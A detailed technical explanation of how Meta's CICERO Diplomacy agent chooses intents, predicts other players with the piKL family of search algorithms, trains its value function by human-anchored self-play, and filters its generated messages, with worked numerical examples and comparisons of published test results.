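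| Italy's possible action | Planner's probability | Imitation intent model's probability | Austria's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both armies hold | 0.40 | 0.30 | 15% |
| Tyrolia supports the attack on Bohemia; Venice holds | 0.25 | 0.45 | 19% |
| Tyrolia attacks Munich; Venice moves to Tyrolia | 0.20 | 0.18 | 17% |
| Tyrolia attacks Trieste; Venice supports it | 0.12 | 0.01 | 10% |
| Tyrolia supports the attack on Bohemia; Venice withdraws to Apulia | 0.03 | 0.06 | 21% |

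The planner's highest probability is 0.40, so an action needs at least 0.04 to qualify. The imitation intent model's highest is 0.45, so the minimum there is 0.045. Austria would gain most if Italy helped with the attack and also withdrew from Venice, but the planner's probability for this is only 0.03. The attack on Trieste meets the planner's minimum but not the intent model's, because players rarely send messages suggesting that a neighbor attack them. Of the three remaining actions, the one where Italy gives support and its unit in Venice holds has the highest score for Austria. CICERO puts it into the intent, and the dialogue model will probably ask Italy for support.

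In this example, Italy's most likely action was to hold both armies. CICERO picked a less likely action for Italy because it was still plausible and was better for Austria. In training, the recipient's half of an intent described what the recipient would do if they went along with a message, so the planner can use that half to make a request during play.

The test against the imitation intent model also helps keep requests similar to those in the dialogue model's training data, which the model writes about best. If a request were strong but unusual, the model might write nonsense. To ensure that the planner considered at least one action that suited the conversation, the program drew one action for CICERO and one for the recipient from the imitation intent model and added them to the planner's shortlist before planning began.

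CICERO uses only the imitation intent model for turns after the current one, because the team considered the later position too uncertain to justify more computing time. Its suggestions to an ally about next season's moves therefore mostly imitate what human players usually do, while its suggestions for the current turn are based on the planner's calculations.

Once the intent is complete, the dialogue model writes the message one token at a time, using nucleus sampling. At each step, the program keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches 90%, then picks one at random in proportion to its probability. This excludes very unlikely tokens but still lets the model produce different messages from the same intent.

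### Better style and better openings

The model's input also includes a player rating, which the program always sets to the top group during games. Like an intent, the rating is a control code, but a much cruder one. The team based it on Elo ratings, which measure strength from game results, so players may have reached the top group through good tactics as much as through good messages.

The style of the messages still varied too much, especially at the start of a game, when the model had no earlier conversation to continue. Language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, so the team asked Diplomacy experts to write good opening messages for the model to follow. In one, Austria offers Germany a demilitarized zone in Tyrolia and Bohemia. In another, the sender calls the alliance between Austria and Turkey underrated and offers to help Turkey gain a center.

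Before CICERO wrote its first message, the program randomly picked two of these texts, addressed to players other than the recipient, and inserted them into the conversation history. The history then showed two friendly, well-composed messages from CICERO, and the dialogue model wrote the next one in the same style. The intent still determined which moves to propose. Because CICERO had not sent the inserted messages, the model could in principle have referred to an offer that nobody had received.

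The team tested the method with 121 pairs of opening messages. In each pair, one message was written with the inserted letters and the other without. The judges saw the messages in random order, did not know which was which, and could say they had no preference. They preferred the message written with the inserted letters in 73% of cases.

### How experts rated the messages

The two experts compared three versions of the dialogue model in 126 situations. They rated whether each message was consistent with the board, whether it was consistent with CICERO's plan, and whether it was notably good by the standard of an average human player. The percentages correspond to the message counts in parentheses.

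| Version | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% (78) | 76.2% (96) | 20.6% (26) | 8.02 |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% (106) | 83.3% (105) | 29.4% (37) | 7.94 |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% (110) | 92.9% (117) | 37.3% (47) | 7.70 |

Adding intents made 12 more messages consistent with the plan, which is unlikely to be chance. Four more messages were consistent with the board, which could easily be chance, and ten more were high quality, which is at best weak evidence of an improvement. Messages from the versions without intents matched the plan surprisingly often even though those versions never received it, probably because many of the messages mentioned no orders or proposed moves so natural that the planner had chosen them too.

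The raters co-wrote the *Science* paper but did not know which version had produced each message. They had chosen situations they found interesting, so the percentages are a better guide to the differences between versions than to how often CICERO made mistakes in ordinary play.

Perplexity measures, without human judgment, how well a model predicts messages that people wrote. The team calculated it on 20,563 messages kept out of training. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Intents reduced perplexity by 0.24, three times as much as the description of the board did. Miller's explanation was that a model learns the language more easily when it does not also have to learn the rules. But part of the gain was inevitable, because the intent model had read each message before labeling it,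 so its labels contained information about the words that the dialogue model had to predict. The lower perplexity shows that the dialogue model used the intents, which was necessary for the planner to control it, but not that it wrote better messages from plans that came from the planner.

The ratings are better evidence on that point. They also show that the control was incomplete, because even with an intent, 9 of the 126 messages did not fit the plan. The experts rated the dialogue model's unfiltered messages, whereas in its games CICERO used filters to remove such contradictions.

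## Predicting the other players and choosing moves

The planner has to predict what the other six players will do before it can choose an action or an intent. CICERO's dialogue-conditional imitation model predicts everyone's orders from the board and the conversation, but other players can manipulate its predictions too easily for the planner to rely on it alone.

### The weakness of pure imitation

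Brown and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a position in which England can convoy an army to Norway or Belgium. Norway is the natural continuation of England's opening, and an imitation model gives it a probability of about 94%. Russia would much rather see the army in Belgium, so it thanks England for agreeing to send it there, although England has not agreed to do so. With this one message added to its input, the same model gives Belgium a probability of 85%.

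The model makes this mistake because such messages usually followed a real agreement in the human games. The invented confirmations worked in labeling for the same reason. Training on more games of the same kind would probably not correct the mistake, since people seldom thank each other for agreements they never made.

The opposite approach is to predict that everyone will play for the highest score. It fails because people miss strong moves and follow conventions a self-taught program does not know. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, compared several agents' predictions with the orders people gave in no-press Diplomacy. DORA, which had learned without human data, predicted only 29.1% of the orders correctly.

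### Balancing habit against self-interest

The same paper introduced piKL, the algorithm at the center of CICERO's planner. piKL treats each turn as a small game of its own, in which all players choose an action at once. It assumes that each player wants a high score but pays a penalty for departing from what people usually do. A player with policy π therefore tries to maximize this quantity:

U = u(π) − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

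Here u(π) is the player's expected score, τ is the anchor policy, and λ is the anchor strength. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / τ(a)), summed over all actions *a*

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. It grows as π puts more probability on actions that are unlikely under τ.

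Suppose CICERO plays France, and England, whose fleet is in the English Channel, has just promised to withdraw. The numbers here are invented. The anchor policy assigns a probability of 0.8 to England withdrawing and 0.2 to it attacking. The value function gives England an expected score of 0.14 if it withdraws and 0.17 if it attacks.

If England follows the anchor policy exactly, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.146, and it has no penalty. If it always attacks, its expected score is 0.17, but the divergence is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.161, which cancels nearly the whole score. At λ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.016, and always attacking is better than following the anchor.

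The best policy lies between these two, and a short formula gives it:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Q(a) is the expected score of action *a*, given the current predictions for the other players. The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the results to add up to 1. At λ = 0.1, the weight for retreating is 0.8 × exp(1.4) = 3.24 and the weight for attacking is 0.2 × exp(1.7) = 1.09, so the probability that England attacks is about 25%. At λ = 0.01, the same three-point advantage multiplies the odds of an attack by exp(3), or about 20, and the probability rises to 83%.

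The anchor strength is the gain in expected score that multiplies the odds of choosing the better action by e, or about 2.7, relative to the odds in the anchor policy. In Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, Noam Brown explained that the algorithm balances what people have done in the past against the fact that they are trying to score, and treats serious mistakes as less likely than minor ones. Economists have long used a similar model of imperfect decisions, called quantal response equilibrium. piKL reduces to it when the anchor policy gives every action the same probability.

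### Repeating the calculation

England's score for attacking depends on what France does, and France's best action depends on what England does. Suppose the 0.17 above is an average of 0.21, the value of attacking if France leaves its coast open, and 0.13, the value if France guards it, with each currently predicted at 50%. Once an attack looks likely, guarding the coast becomes more attractive for France. If the probability that France guards it rises to 75%, attacking is worth only 0.15. At λ = 0.01, the formula would then give an attack a probability of 40% instead of 83%.

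piKL deals with this by repeating the calculation and averaging the results. On iteration *t*, it updates each prediction like this:

new average = (t − 1)/t × old average + 1/t × latest policy

If the average probability of an attack after three iterations is 0.60 and the fourth calculation gives 0.40, the new average is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.55. Each further iteration changes the average less, so the predictions stop swinging back and forth. (CICERO's version of the formula also includes a smoothing term that shrinks over time. According to Brown and colleagues, leaving it out makes little difference.)

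The mathematical guarantees are strongest for two-player zero-sum games, where the policies settle on an equilibrium in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone, after accounting for the penalty. Two Diplomacy players can both gain at a third's expense, so the guarantee for them is weaker. It says that over many iterations, neither could have done much better on average with any single fixed policy.

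Experiments are therefore more informative than the proofs about how well piKL works in Diplomacy. Jacob and colleagues tested its predictions on 226 human no-press games and its strength in 700 games per setting against six copies of the imitation model. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as accurately as the imitation model did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, which gives only a mild pull toward human play, it beat similar searches that had no penalty by about 5% in score and about 6% in prediction accuracy.

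In no-press Diplomacy, piKL only matched the imitation model's accuracy at predicting people, which doesn't support Brown's claim to Popular Science that it models people much better than the initial prediction from human data does. Jacob and colleagues found that a related kind of search improved prediction in chess and Go, but by at most 1.1 percentage points when each model predicted players like those it had learned from. Judging from these tests, piKL's main advantage over imitation is that it plays far better without predicting people any worse.

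### Allowing for different types of player

CICERO uses a variant of piKL called DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), which Bakhtin and colleagues developed for Diplodocus, the no-press agent. On each iteration, the program draws a λ at random for each player, whereas a single λ would treat all players as equally attached to habit. Each value can stand for a type of player, with high-λ players doing what people usually do and low-λ players relying more on calculation. The range of λ values represents CICERO's uncertainty about which type it is facing.

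CICERO uses six values between 0.001 and 0.3, each about three times the one before. In the example of the English fleet, with the scores held at 0.14 and 0.17, they give very different predictions:

| λ | Probability that England attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | almost 100% |
| 0.003 | almost 100% |
| 0.010 | 84% |
| 0.031 | 40% |
| 0.096 | 25% |
| 0.300 | 22% |

All six values are equally likely, so the overall probability of an attack is about 62%. A single λ of about 0.016 would give the same figure, but the two methods differ when a player has more to gain by attacking. If attacking were worth ten points more than retreating, the probability that England keeps its word would be less than 1% with the single λ. It would still be about 24% with the mixture, because some types of player keep to habit even when they lose many points by doing so. CICERO's planner therefore looks for actions that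 work well both against players who keep to habit and against players who pursue points.

In the pairwise calculations, CICERO treats its own λ as uncertain too, because the other players don't know its type, but it uses a low λ to choose the action it actually plays.

The Diplodocus paper has some evidence that predicting opponents this way helps. One of its agents, BRBot, was trained to respond as well as possible to opponents who purely imitate people. In games among a mixed group of agents, BRBot averaged 18%, while the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%. In the tournament with people, the gap was much smaller (23% against 26% and 27%) and within the margin of error. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) used the same idea of a range of λ values to model people of varying skill in Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

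CICERO also adjusts the six values to the position. The team had noticed, informally, that people seem less sensitive to a given difference in value when the whole position is volatile. The program therefore plays out the current turn 100 times with the board network's policy and measures how much a player's expected score varies. It multiplies λ by

√(variance + 0.01²) / 0.05

A standard deviation of 0.05, typical at the start of a game, leaves λ nearly unchanged, and one of 0.10 doubles it. On the first turn, the program also multiplies every λ by ten so that CICERO predicts and plays the variety of openings that people use.

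### Choosing candidate actions

Before running piKL, the program makes a shortlist of actions for each player. It samples 30 actions from the anchor policy, the only policy used at this stage that takes the conversation into account. This sampling is slow and can miss good moves that people rarely play. The program therefore samples up to 1,024 more actions from the board network's policy, which needs much less computation, and keeps the 30 that are most likely under that policy.

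The anchor model then calculates how likely each of these 60 actions is, given the conversation, and the program keeps the 35 most likely. A strong but unusual move can be among the 60, but the program drops it if the anchor model gives it too low a probability for a human player. The planner cannot choose a dropped move, however good it is.

### Separate calculations for private conversations

Diplodocus calculated all seven players' policies together, which worked well in a game without messages. In full Diplomacy, this method would assume that players have information they don't. Suppose CICERO plays Austria and has secretly arranged with Italy to attack the German army in Bohemia. The joint calculation would predict Germany's response as though Germany had overheard the arrangement. CICERO might then abandon a good plan because it expected a defense that the real Germany had no reason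 to mount.

CICERO avoids this by running a separate calculation for each of the other six players. When CICERO plays Austria, both players' anchor policies in the calculation for Germany depend on the messages Austria and Germany have exchanged, not on Austria's talks with Italy. If Austria has promised Germany peace, its anchor policy in this calculation will be fairly peaceful, whatever it is planning with Italy. Meta AI explains that CICERO predicts both what the other players will do and what they think CICERO will do.

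Each of these calculations has 256 iterations. On every iteration, the program:

1. draws a λ for CICERO and one for the other player;
2. draws an action for each of them from the policies that piKL gives for those values;
3. uses the board network to fill in orders for the remaining five players that fit with these two actions;
4. applies the rules of the game and gets expected scores from the value function, which the team trained through self-play;
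5. updates the two players' policies.

The third step allows for deals that CICERO can't see, because the board network predicts orders that fit together.

This process gives CICERO a predicted policy for each opponent. It uses these policies to choose intents, and similar predictions later help it reject messages that would hurt its position. The predictions assume that players keep secrets. If Italy tells Germany about the plan for Bohemia, the messages between Austria and Germany may not reveal this, and CICERO will probably underestimate Germany's defense.

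### Restoring coordination that CICERO cannot see

The six predictions are separate, so simply combining them would make allies look uncoordinated. In an example from Brown and colleagues, Germany has privately agreed to support France into either the Ruhr or Munich. CICERO does not know which, but it should expect Germany to support whichever move France makes.

To restore this coordination, the program draws 1,000 combinations of actions for the six other players from their separate policies. It then gives each combination a weight:

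weight = P(all six actions together) / (P(action 1) × P(action 2) × … × P(action 6))

All these probabilities come from the board network's policy. The numerator is the probability it gives to the whole combination, and the denominator is the probability the combination would have if the players acted independently. The weight is therefore above 1 when the combination is more likely than it would be under independence. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

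This example uses invented numbers and includes only France and Germany. CICERO's separate predictions give France a 70% chance of moving to the Ruhr and 30% of moving to Munich. They give Germany a 60% chance of supporting a move to the Ruhr and 40% of supporting one to Munich. Under the board network's policy, each option has a 50% probability, but the two players' orders match 90% of the time.

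| France moves to | Germany supports a move to | Separate predictions | Weight | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr | Ruhr | 42% | 1.8 | 71% |
| Ruhr | Munich | 28% | 0.2 | 5% |
| Munich | Ruhr | 18% | 0.2 | 3% |
| Munich | Munich | 12% | 1.8 | 20% |

The probability that the orders match rises from 54% to about 91%. The Ruhr remains the more likely target, as it was in the predictions based on CICERO's own conversations. The board network has no information about what France and Germany agreed in this game, so the method can restore only coordination that is common in such positions.

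### Choosing CICERO's own action

CICERO now has a prediction of how the other six players will move together, and it chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 × ln τ(a)

The first term is CICERO's expected score if it plays *a* against the predicted moves. The second favors actions that a person would probably play in CICERO's place, given the conversation. If CICERO has promised Italy support, orders that keep the promise usually have a higher probability under τ.

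At λ = 0.003, this preference is weak. Suppose keeping the promise has an anchor probability of 0.60 and breaking it has 0.05. The difference between the second terms is 0.003 × ln(0.60/0.05), or about 0.0075, so CICERO breaks the promise if doing so would raise its expected score by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. In the scoring example given earlier, capturing a single supply center was worth almost six points to France.

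The team chose a lower λ here than most of the values used in the pair calculations. Human habits and recent promises are good evidence of what other players will do, but the most humanlike action may be a mistake when CICERO chooses its own move, and Bakhtin and colleagues wanted it to be free to play something better. Brown and colleagues report that even this small λ made CICERO favor actions consistent with its messages when several actions had similar values.

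There is some evidence that the planner benefits from the conversation. In simulated games against six imitation agents, a version of CICERO that sent no messages but used those it received averaged 13.7%, while a version that also ignored incoming messages averaged 10.8%. With 280 games per version, the difference could still be due to chance.

### Three replies from England

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the effect of messages with another position in which CICERO plays France. France and England are fighting, and both would be better off stopping. CICERO proposes that they stop so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers then gave CICERO three replies and compared its plans after each.

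| England's reply | CICERO's prediction or assessment | CICERO's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if France's fleet goes back to the North Atlantic | England withdraws to the North Sea with a probability of 85% | Withdraws the fleet as agreed and starts moving armies away from the coast |
| Refuses, because France has been fighting it all game and might betray it | England attacks with a probability of about 90% | Attacks Edinburgh with the fleet and keeps armies on the coast |
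| Agrees, but only if France also moves its units out of Kiel and Holland | Leaving Kiel and Holland would make France too vulnerable | Withdraws the fleet but keeps armies on the coast |

The board was the same each time, so the replies alone changed the plans. The first two replies changed the anchor policy, and therefore CICERO's prediction of England's orders. The third was also friendly, and an agent that only imitated people might well have accepted the whole offer. CICERO's planner rejected the part with a low expected score and kept the part that made sense.

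However, the third reply is a bad offer rather than a clear lie, and the first shows that CICERO can be quite trusting. If England had sent the first reply while planning to attack, CICERO would still have moved armies away from the coast, because it would have estimated only a 15% chance that England would not withdraw.

### Protection against lies

This planning is CICERO's protection against other players' lies. A message changes the anchor policy, and piKL then adjusts the prediction according to how much the sender would gain by doing something else. No part of CICERO labels an incoming message as true or false, and the lie score described earlier served only to clean the training data. In *Should I Trust You?* (2025), Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues later built a lie detector using CICERO's value function.

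CICERO therefore rates a promise as less likely to be kept if keeping it would hurt the speaker, and more likely if it would help. These predictions are least reliable when a liar's promised move looks nearly as good for the liar as the betrayal. The value function's estimate of what the liar would gain may also be wrong.

CICERO can more easily resist false claims about its own plans, because it can compare the scores of its options. Suppose it plays England in the earlier example and receives Russia's false thanks. The anchor policy now gives Belgium 0.85 and Norway 0.10 (an invented number). If Norway is worth 0.18 to England and Belgium 0.15, the final formula gives Norway 0.18 + 0.003 × ln 0.10 = 0.173 and Belgium 0.15 + 0.003 × ln 0.85 = 0.150, so the army goes to Norway.

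Planning does not quite eliminate this weakness, although Brown and colleagues write that it does. With these anchor probabilities, the false thanks would still change the decision if Norway's advantage were smaller than about 0.6 percentage points. But CICERO would then lose very little by its own estimate, whereas an imitation agent might make a disastrous move because of the message.

Simulated games support the claim that CICERO is much harder to manipulate than an imitation agent. When the team changed a setting so that CICERO sent about four times as many messages, its average score against six imitation agents rose from 32.0% to 50.4%. Against six ordinary copies of CICERO, the same change raised its score only from 14.3% to 15.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra messages were mostly friendly and not designed to deceive, so the games did not test whether CICERO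 could withstand a skilled liar.

The 24 games with people in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* offer more direct evidence. The researchers counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient played a suggested move that had not been in the recipient's original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts with other people but only 8.6% with CICERO. This is what we would expect from an agent that checks every proposal against its own interests. However, the figures cover honest suggestions as well as lies, so CICERO may also have turned down some good advice.

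The players in these games knew they were facing a machine, and they marked their own lies, which came to 273 messages to CICERO and 45 to other people. The study reports these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all messages people sent, which exaggerates the contrast, since people wrote more than twice as often to CICERO as to each other. People lied in about 5% of their messages to CICERO and about 2% of their messages to each other, but the counts do not show how many of the lies worked.

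### Planning only the current turn

According to the study, people told the extra lies because they believed CICERO would not hold a grudge. That belief has some basis, since CICERO's planner plans only the current turn and leaves everything later to a value function that receives no messages.

Suppose Austria could gain three points by breaking a promise to Italy and taking Venice. An experienced player would subtract something for the years in which Italy will seek revenge or refuse to cooperate. CICERO subtracts only what the new position and recent orders imply about future play, plus a small penalty for acting inconsistently with its messages. If Italy betrays CICERO, the angry messages and hostile orders can make the anchor policy less trusting on later turns, as they would a person, but only while they remain in the model's input.

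Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but Meta AI was less careful in its announcement, saying that CICERO can work out that it will need a particular player's support later and then devise a strategy to win that player's favor. CICERO's planner does not devise such strategies, though its dialogue model can write messages that sound like them because people wrote such messages in its training data.

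## Learning the value of positions without losing human conventions

Because the planner simulates only the current turn, it needs an estimate of what each resulting position is worth. CICERO runs 256 iterations for each of its six opponents, so one round of planning produces at least 1,536 positions to evaluate.

Playing all of these out to the end of the game would take far too long. Gray and colleagues had the same problem with SearchBot, their agent for the silent game. SearchBot usually simulated two or three movement turns, then estimated the final scores with a value network trained on 46,148 human games. Simulating more than three or four turns brought no improvement. Even so, SearchBot typically took 2 to 20 minutes per turn. CICERO had five minutes for a whole negotiation, so its value function had to cover everything after the current turn.

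### Why human games are not enough

The simplest way to train a value function is to give a network positions from human games with the final scores. But webDiplomacy's records contain only about 100,000 final results, and Bakhtin and colleagues call such a result an extremely noisy measure of an earlier position's value. France may be doing very well in 1903 and still finish with nothing because an ally attacks it in 1906. Every position France had in that game, including the good ones, then gets a training score of zero.

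Suppose, for illustration, that positions of a certain kind are worth 20% to France on average, and that individual game scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of *n* games then has a standard error of 20/√n points, so reducing the error to one point takes 400 games. A one-point error can easily change which action the planner chooses. After the opening, few positions will occur close to 400 times, so the network has to generalize from positions that only look similar.

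The results of human games also reflect the players' mistakes. For example, attackers cannot break an arrangement of units called a stalemate line as long as the defender gives the right orders. But if many defenders in the data gave the wrong orders, the network will undervalue the line for a player who would hold it.

Self-play removes the shortage of games and can train a value function on better play than the average human's, but those games also have to resemble games with people. In a two-player zero-sum game, each position has a single correct value, which is the score when both sides play as well as possible. With seven players there is no such value, because how good France's position is depends on whom England and Germany will side with and how they do it.

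### What self-play from scratch achieved

DORA, which learned without human data in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, shows how large this difference is. On each turn of a practice game, it searched for a set of policies in which no player would gain by changing their own policy alone, then trained its networks on the result.

This worked extremely well in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against five leading players of that version, including the one ranked first on webDiplomacy. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the much harder side. Its overall average was 87%, or 78% after correcting for luck.

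In the seven-player game, an equal share is 14.3%. The table shows what happened when one agent played against six copies of another.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot, which had learned from human games, did far worse among DORAs than DORA did among SearchBots, so DORA was not simply a weak player. But DORA also did badly among agents trained by the same method from a different random start. Each run had apparently settled on its own conventions. This can happen easily in Diplomacy because a support order has to match the supported move exactly. Two allies may be able to attack equally well through either of two regions, but a player used to one will fail to coordinate with a partner used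 to the other.

DORA later played 50 silent games in the human tournament that tested Diplodocus. Its mean score of 13% was roughly average but far below the scores of the two Diplodocus agents, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants with at least five games. Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three experts to review games without telling them which agent had played. One wrote that DORA did not seem to account for vindictiveness, and another that it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. DORA had trained against copies of itself, which presumably gave it little reason to learn about grudges.

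Starting self-play from human data helps, but the agent can still drift away from human play. The DORA team trained another agent from networks that had learned from human games, and kept using the human-trained network to propose actions during self-play. With more self-play, the agent got worse at playing with others, and its score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. A version that also updated its proposals did worse, scoring 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000.

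### A joint model of seven players

Diplodocus avoided this drift by using piKL, which penalizes departures from human play, on every turn of its practice games. The human anchor policy stayed the same throughout training, so small departures could not add up. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the more strongly anchored of the two versions improved its score considerably while still predicting human moves well. DORA's predictions of human moves got worse as it trained.

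Diplodocus had a separate anchor policy for each player, which is reasonable when players cannot talk. In full Diplomacy, players arrange their moves in private conversations, and simulating these in training would have taken too much computation. CICERO instead took its anchor from the board network, as trained on human games. Because this network predicts all seven players' orders together, its predictions already reflect the effects of conversation.

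Suppose Austria is considering an attack on the German army in Bohemia, and Italy can support the attack. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the other players' orders.

| Austria and Italy | Joint model of human play | Same habits, chosen independently | Austria's expected score | Italy's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with support | 30% | 12% | 20% | 17% |
| Attack without support | 5% | 23% | 14% | 16% |
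| Support but no attack | 5% | 23% | 16% | 15% |
| Neither | 60% | 42% | 16% | 16% |

In both models, Austria attacks 35% of the time and Italy gives support 35% of the time. In the joint model, these orders usually occur together, because the people in the data had talked first. An Austrian attack has Italian support in 30 of 35 cases and is worth 19.1% to Austria on average. If the players chose independently, only 35% of attacks would have support, and attacking would be worth 16.1%, hardly more than staying put. Germany would also face a supported attack only 12% of the time, compared with 30% in the joint model, so a value function trained with independent players would overestimate how safe Germany is.

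Without messages, the joint model treats an Austrian attack as a sign that Austria and Italy have probably made a deal. This is a sensible assumption for later turns, since the players have not yet had the conversations that will take place in them.

### Updating the joint policy

Bakhtin and colleagues call their joint version of the algorithm CoShar piKL, short for "correlated and shared". On each iteration it computes a new policy for all seven players at once:

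π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp((Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) + … + Q₇(a₇)) / λ)

Here *a* is a combination of seven actions, one per player, and τ(a) is its probability under the joint human model. Qᵢ(aᵢ) is player *i*'s expected score from its own action, assuming the others play the actions that usually accompany it. As in ordinary piKL, the algorithm then averages the new policy with the earlier ones. If the players' actions in the human model were independent, the two algorithms would be identical.

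In the example, attacking is worth 19.1% to Austria, and not attacking is worth 16%. Supporting is worth 16.7% to Italy, and not supporting is worth 16%. With λ at 0.03, the value the team used in training, one application of the formula raises the probability of a supported attack from 30% to 57%. The probability of an unsupported attack rises only from 5% to 8%. Austria and Italy both play for a higher score than human players did, but still coordinate as they do.

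### Why the program takes only one step at a time

The team could not run this calculation in full. If each of the seven players has 35 possible actions, there are 35⁷, or about 64 billion, combinations. The program would need a probability for each of them, on every iteration and on every turn of every practice game.

The team therefore used an approximation that it called Correlated Best Response. On each turn, the program:

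1. estimates Qᵢ for each player's candidate actions by sampling the other players' orders from the current policy network;
2. applies the ordinary piKL formula to each player separately and draws combinations of actions from the results;
3. weights each combination by importance sampling, as the planner does in real games, but with probabilities from the joint human model instead of the trained policy;
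4. draws a final sample from the weighted combinations.

In the example, the separate policies produce too few supported attacks, so each supported attack receives a weight of 0.30/0.1225, or about 2.4. An unsupported attack receives about 0.2.

CoShar piKL would repeat its update many times before settling on a policy for one position. The approximation instead makes one small adjustment to the policy network, toward the 100 combinations in the final sample. The updates are repeated over the whole of training, as similar positions recur.

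The value function learns from the same games. The program estimates the players' average expected scores after the current turn and trains the network to predict those scores from the present position. For example, if the network gives France 18% but the positions one turn later average 21%, training moves its estimate toward 21%. Real final scores are used only at the end of a game, and they affect the values of earlier positions gradually, over many games. A single late betrayal therefore affects the value of a 1903 position much less than it would if the network were trained directly on final scores.

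Some computers generated games while others trained the networks and periodically sent out new versions. The policy network was also trained to predict everyone's orders given those of one or two players, because the planner later uses it to predict the other five players' orders.

### Tests of the value function

Bakhtin and colleagues considered many tests with people impractical, so they compared four value functions in games against other programs. In one test, the six opponents were imitation agents whose orders came from a single joint policy, so they coordinated as people might after talking. In the other, the opponents each searched for good moves independently.

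| Training of the value function | Score against six coordinating agents | Score among independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, independent players | 45% | 17% |
| Human games, joint model | 46% | 15% |
| Self-play with separate anchors (the Diplodocus method) | 47% | 26% |
| Self-play with a joint anchor (CICERO) | 55% | 22% |

The margins of error are about one point. (The first two functions did not learn from final scores alone. They used a method from Jacob and colleagues that adds simulated play by an imitation model.)

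Against coordinating opponents, the earlier self-play method was hardly better than learning from human games, while CICERO's method gained another eight points. Among independent agents, the earlier self-play method did better than CICERO's. This would be expected if CICERO's value function had learned to anticipate coordination, which is a mistake when the other players do not coordinate. The test with coordinating opponents is more relevant to a game in which people talk, but it also favors CICERO's method, because the opponents coordinated according to the same kind of joint imitation model that had served as the anchor in training. Real players make deals less predictably, so the advantage against them may well be smaller than eight points.

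A separate test measured the benefit of coordination directly. Six imitation agents played against one agent that searched for good moves. The six took 47% of the total score between them when they chose their orders independently, and 52% when they drew their orders from a joint model of the same human games. CICERO's self-play policy raised this to 54%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. But a single agent using that policy scored 20% against six coordinating imitation agents, while the imitation policies scored 13%.

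In the earlier test of the complete agent, using values learned only from human games lowered CICERO's score from 32.0% to 25.8% against six imitation agents, and from 14.3% to 8.2% against six normal copies of CICERO. The second drop is proportionally larger, perhaps because imitation agents make so many mistakes that misjudging a position does less harm against them. It may also exaggerate the benefit of self-play, since the six opponents shared a value function that the altered agent lacked, and DORA's results show how badly an agent can do when its expectations differ from everyone else's. The imitation agents did not use the self-play values, so the drop of about six points against them is the safer estimate of that benefit.

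## Rejecting bad messages before they are sent

CICERO's dialogue model often wrote bad messages, even when it had a good plan to express. CICERO sent 5,277 messages in its 40 league games, about 130 per game, and a single absurd one could lose it an ally. The program therefore generated several candidates for each message and ran them through a series of filters.

### What went wrong

The dialogue model contradicted its earlier messages, referred to moves that never happened and discussed plans that were impossible on the board. Its counts of armies or territories were often off by one or two. It also made up details about a personal life, earlier games and trouble with the website, because webDiplomacy's players often chat about such things.

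In *AUTOREPLY*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2023) collected similar mistakes from simpler Diplomacy chatbots. Experienced players read 5,885 messages from 13 games the chatbots had played against each other, and marked 12% as nonsense. In one, Germany told England that it would move a fleet to Helgoland Bight so that it could take Belgium, but the move didn't help with that. In another, Russia told Italy that Italy should have taken Marseilles when it had the chance, but Italy already held it. Both messages read naturally, so a reader would notice the mistakes only by checking the board.

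A curt or incoherent message also makes more of them likely, because the dialogue model tends to match the style of the conversation so far. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) measured a simple case, in which a language model gave a higher probability to repeating a sentence the more often it had already appeared in the text. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) attributes this to repetition in the training data, and CICERO's human games contained a lot of it. *DharmaOCR* (2026) describes the same problem in newer models that convert scanned documents into text. A strange message could also lead a player to ask for an explanation, and explaining its reasons was one of the things the dialogue model did worst.

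### Sixteen classifiers trained on damaged messages

Bakhtin and colleagues had far too few messages that experts had labeled as nonsense to train a large classifier. They therefore generated nonsense messages, mostly by corrupting human ones, and trained 16 classifiers to distinguish them from the originals.

Their main method was to blank out stretches of one to three words until half of a message was gone, then have a BART-large network fill in the blanks. This network received neither the board nor the conversation, so its additions fit the sentence but were often false. For example, if Italy had offered to support an attack on Bohemia, the network might replace Bohemia with Galicia, which no Italian unit could reach. A classifier that receives the board can learn to detect such errors.

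The other methods produced more specific mistakes. The last column shows how many candidate messages each classifier rejected in the league games.

| Type of nonsense | How the team made it | Classifiers | Rejected by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refilled blanks | As described above | 8 | 9–20% |
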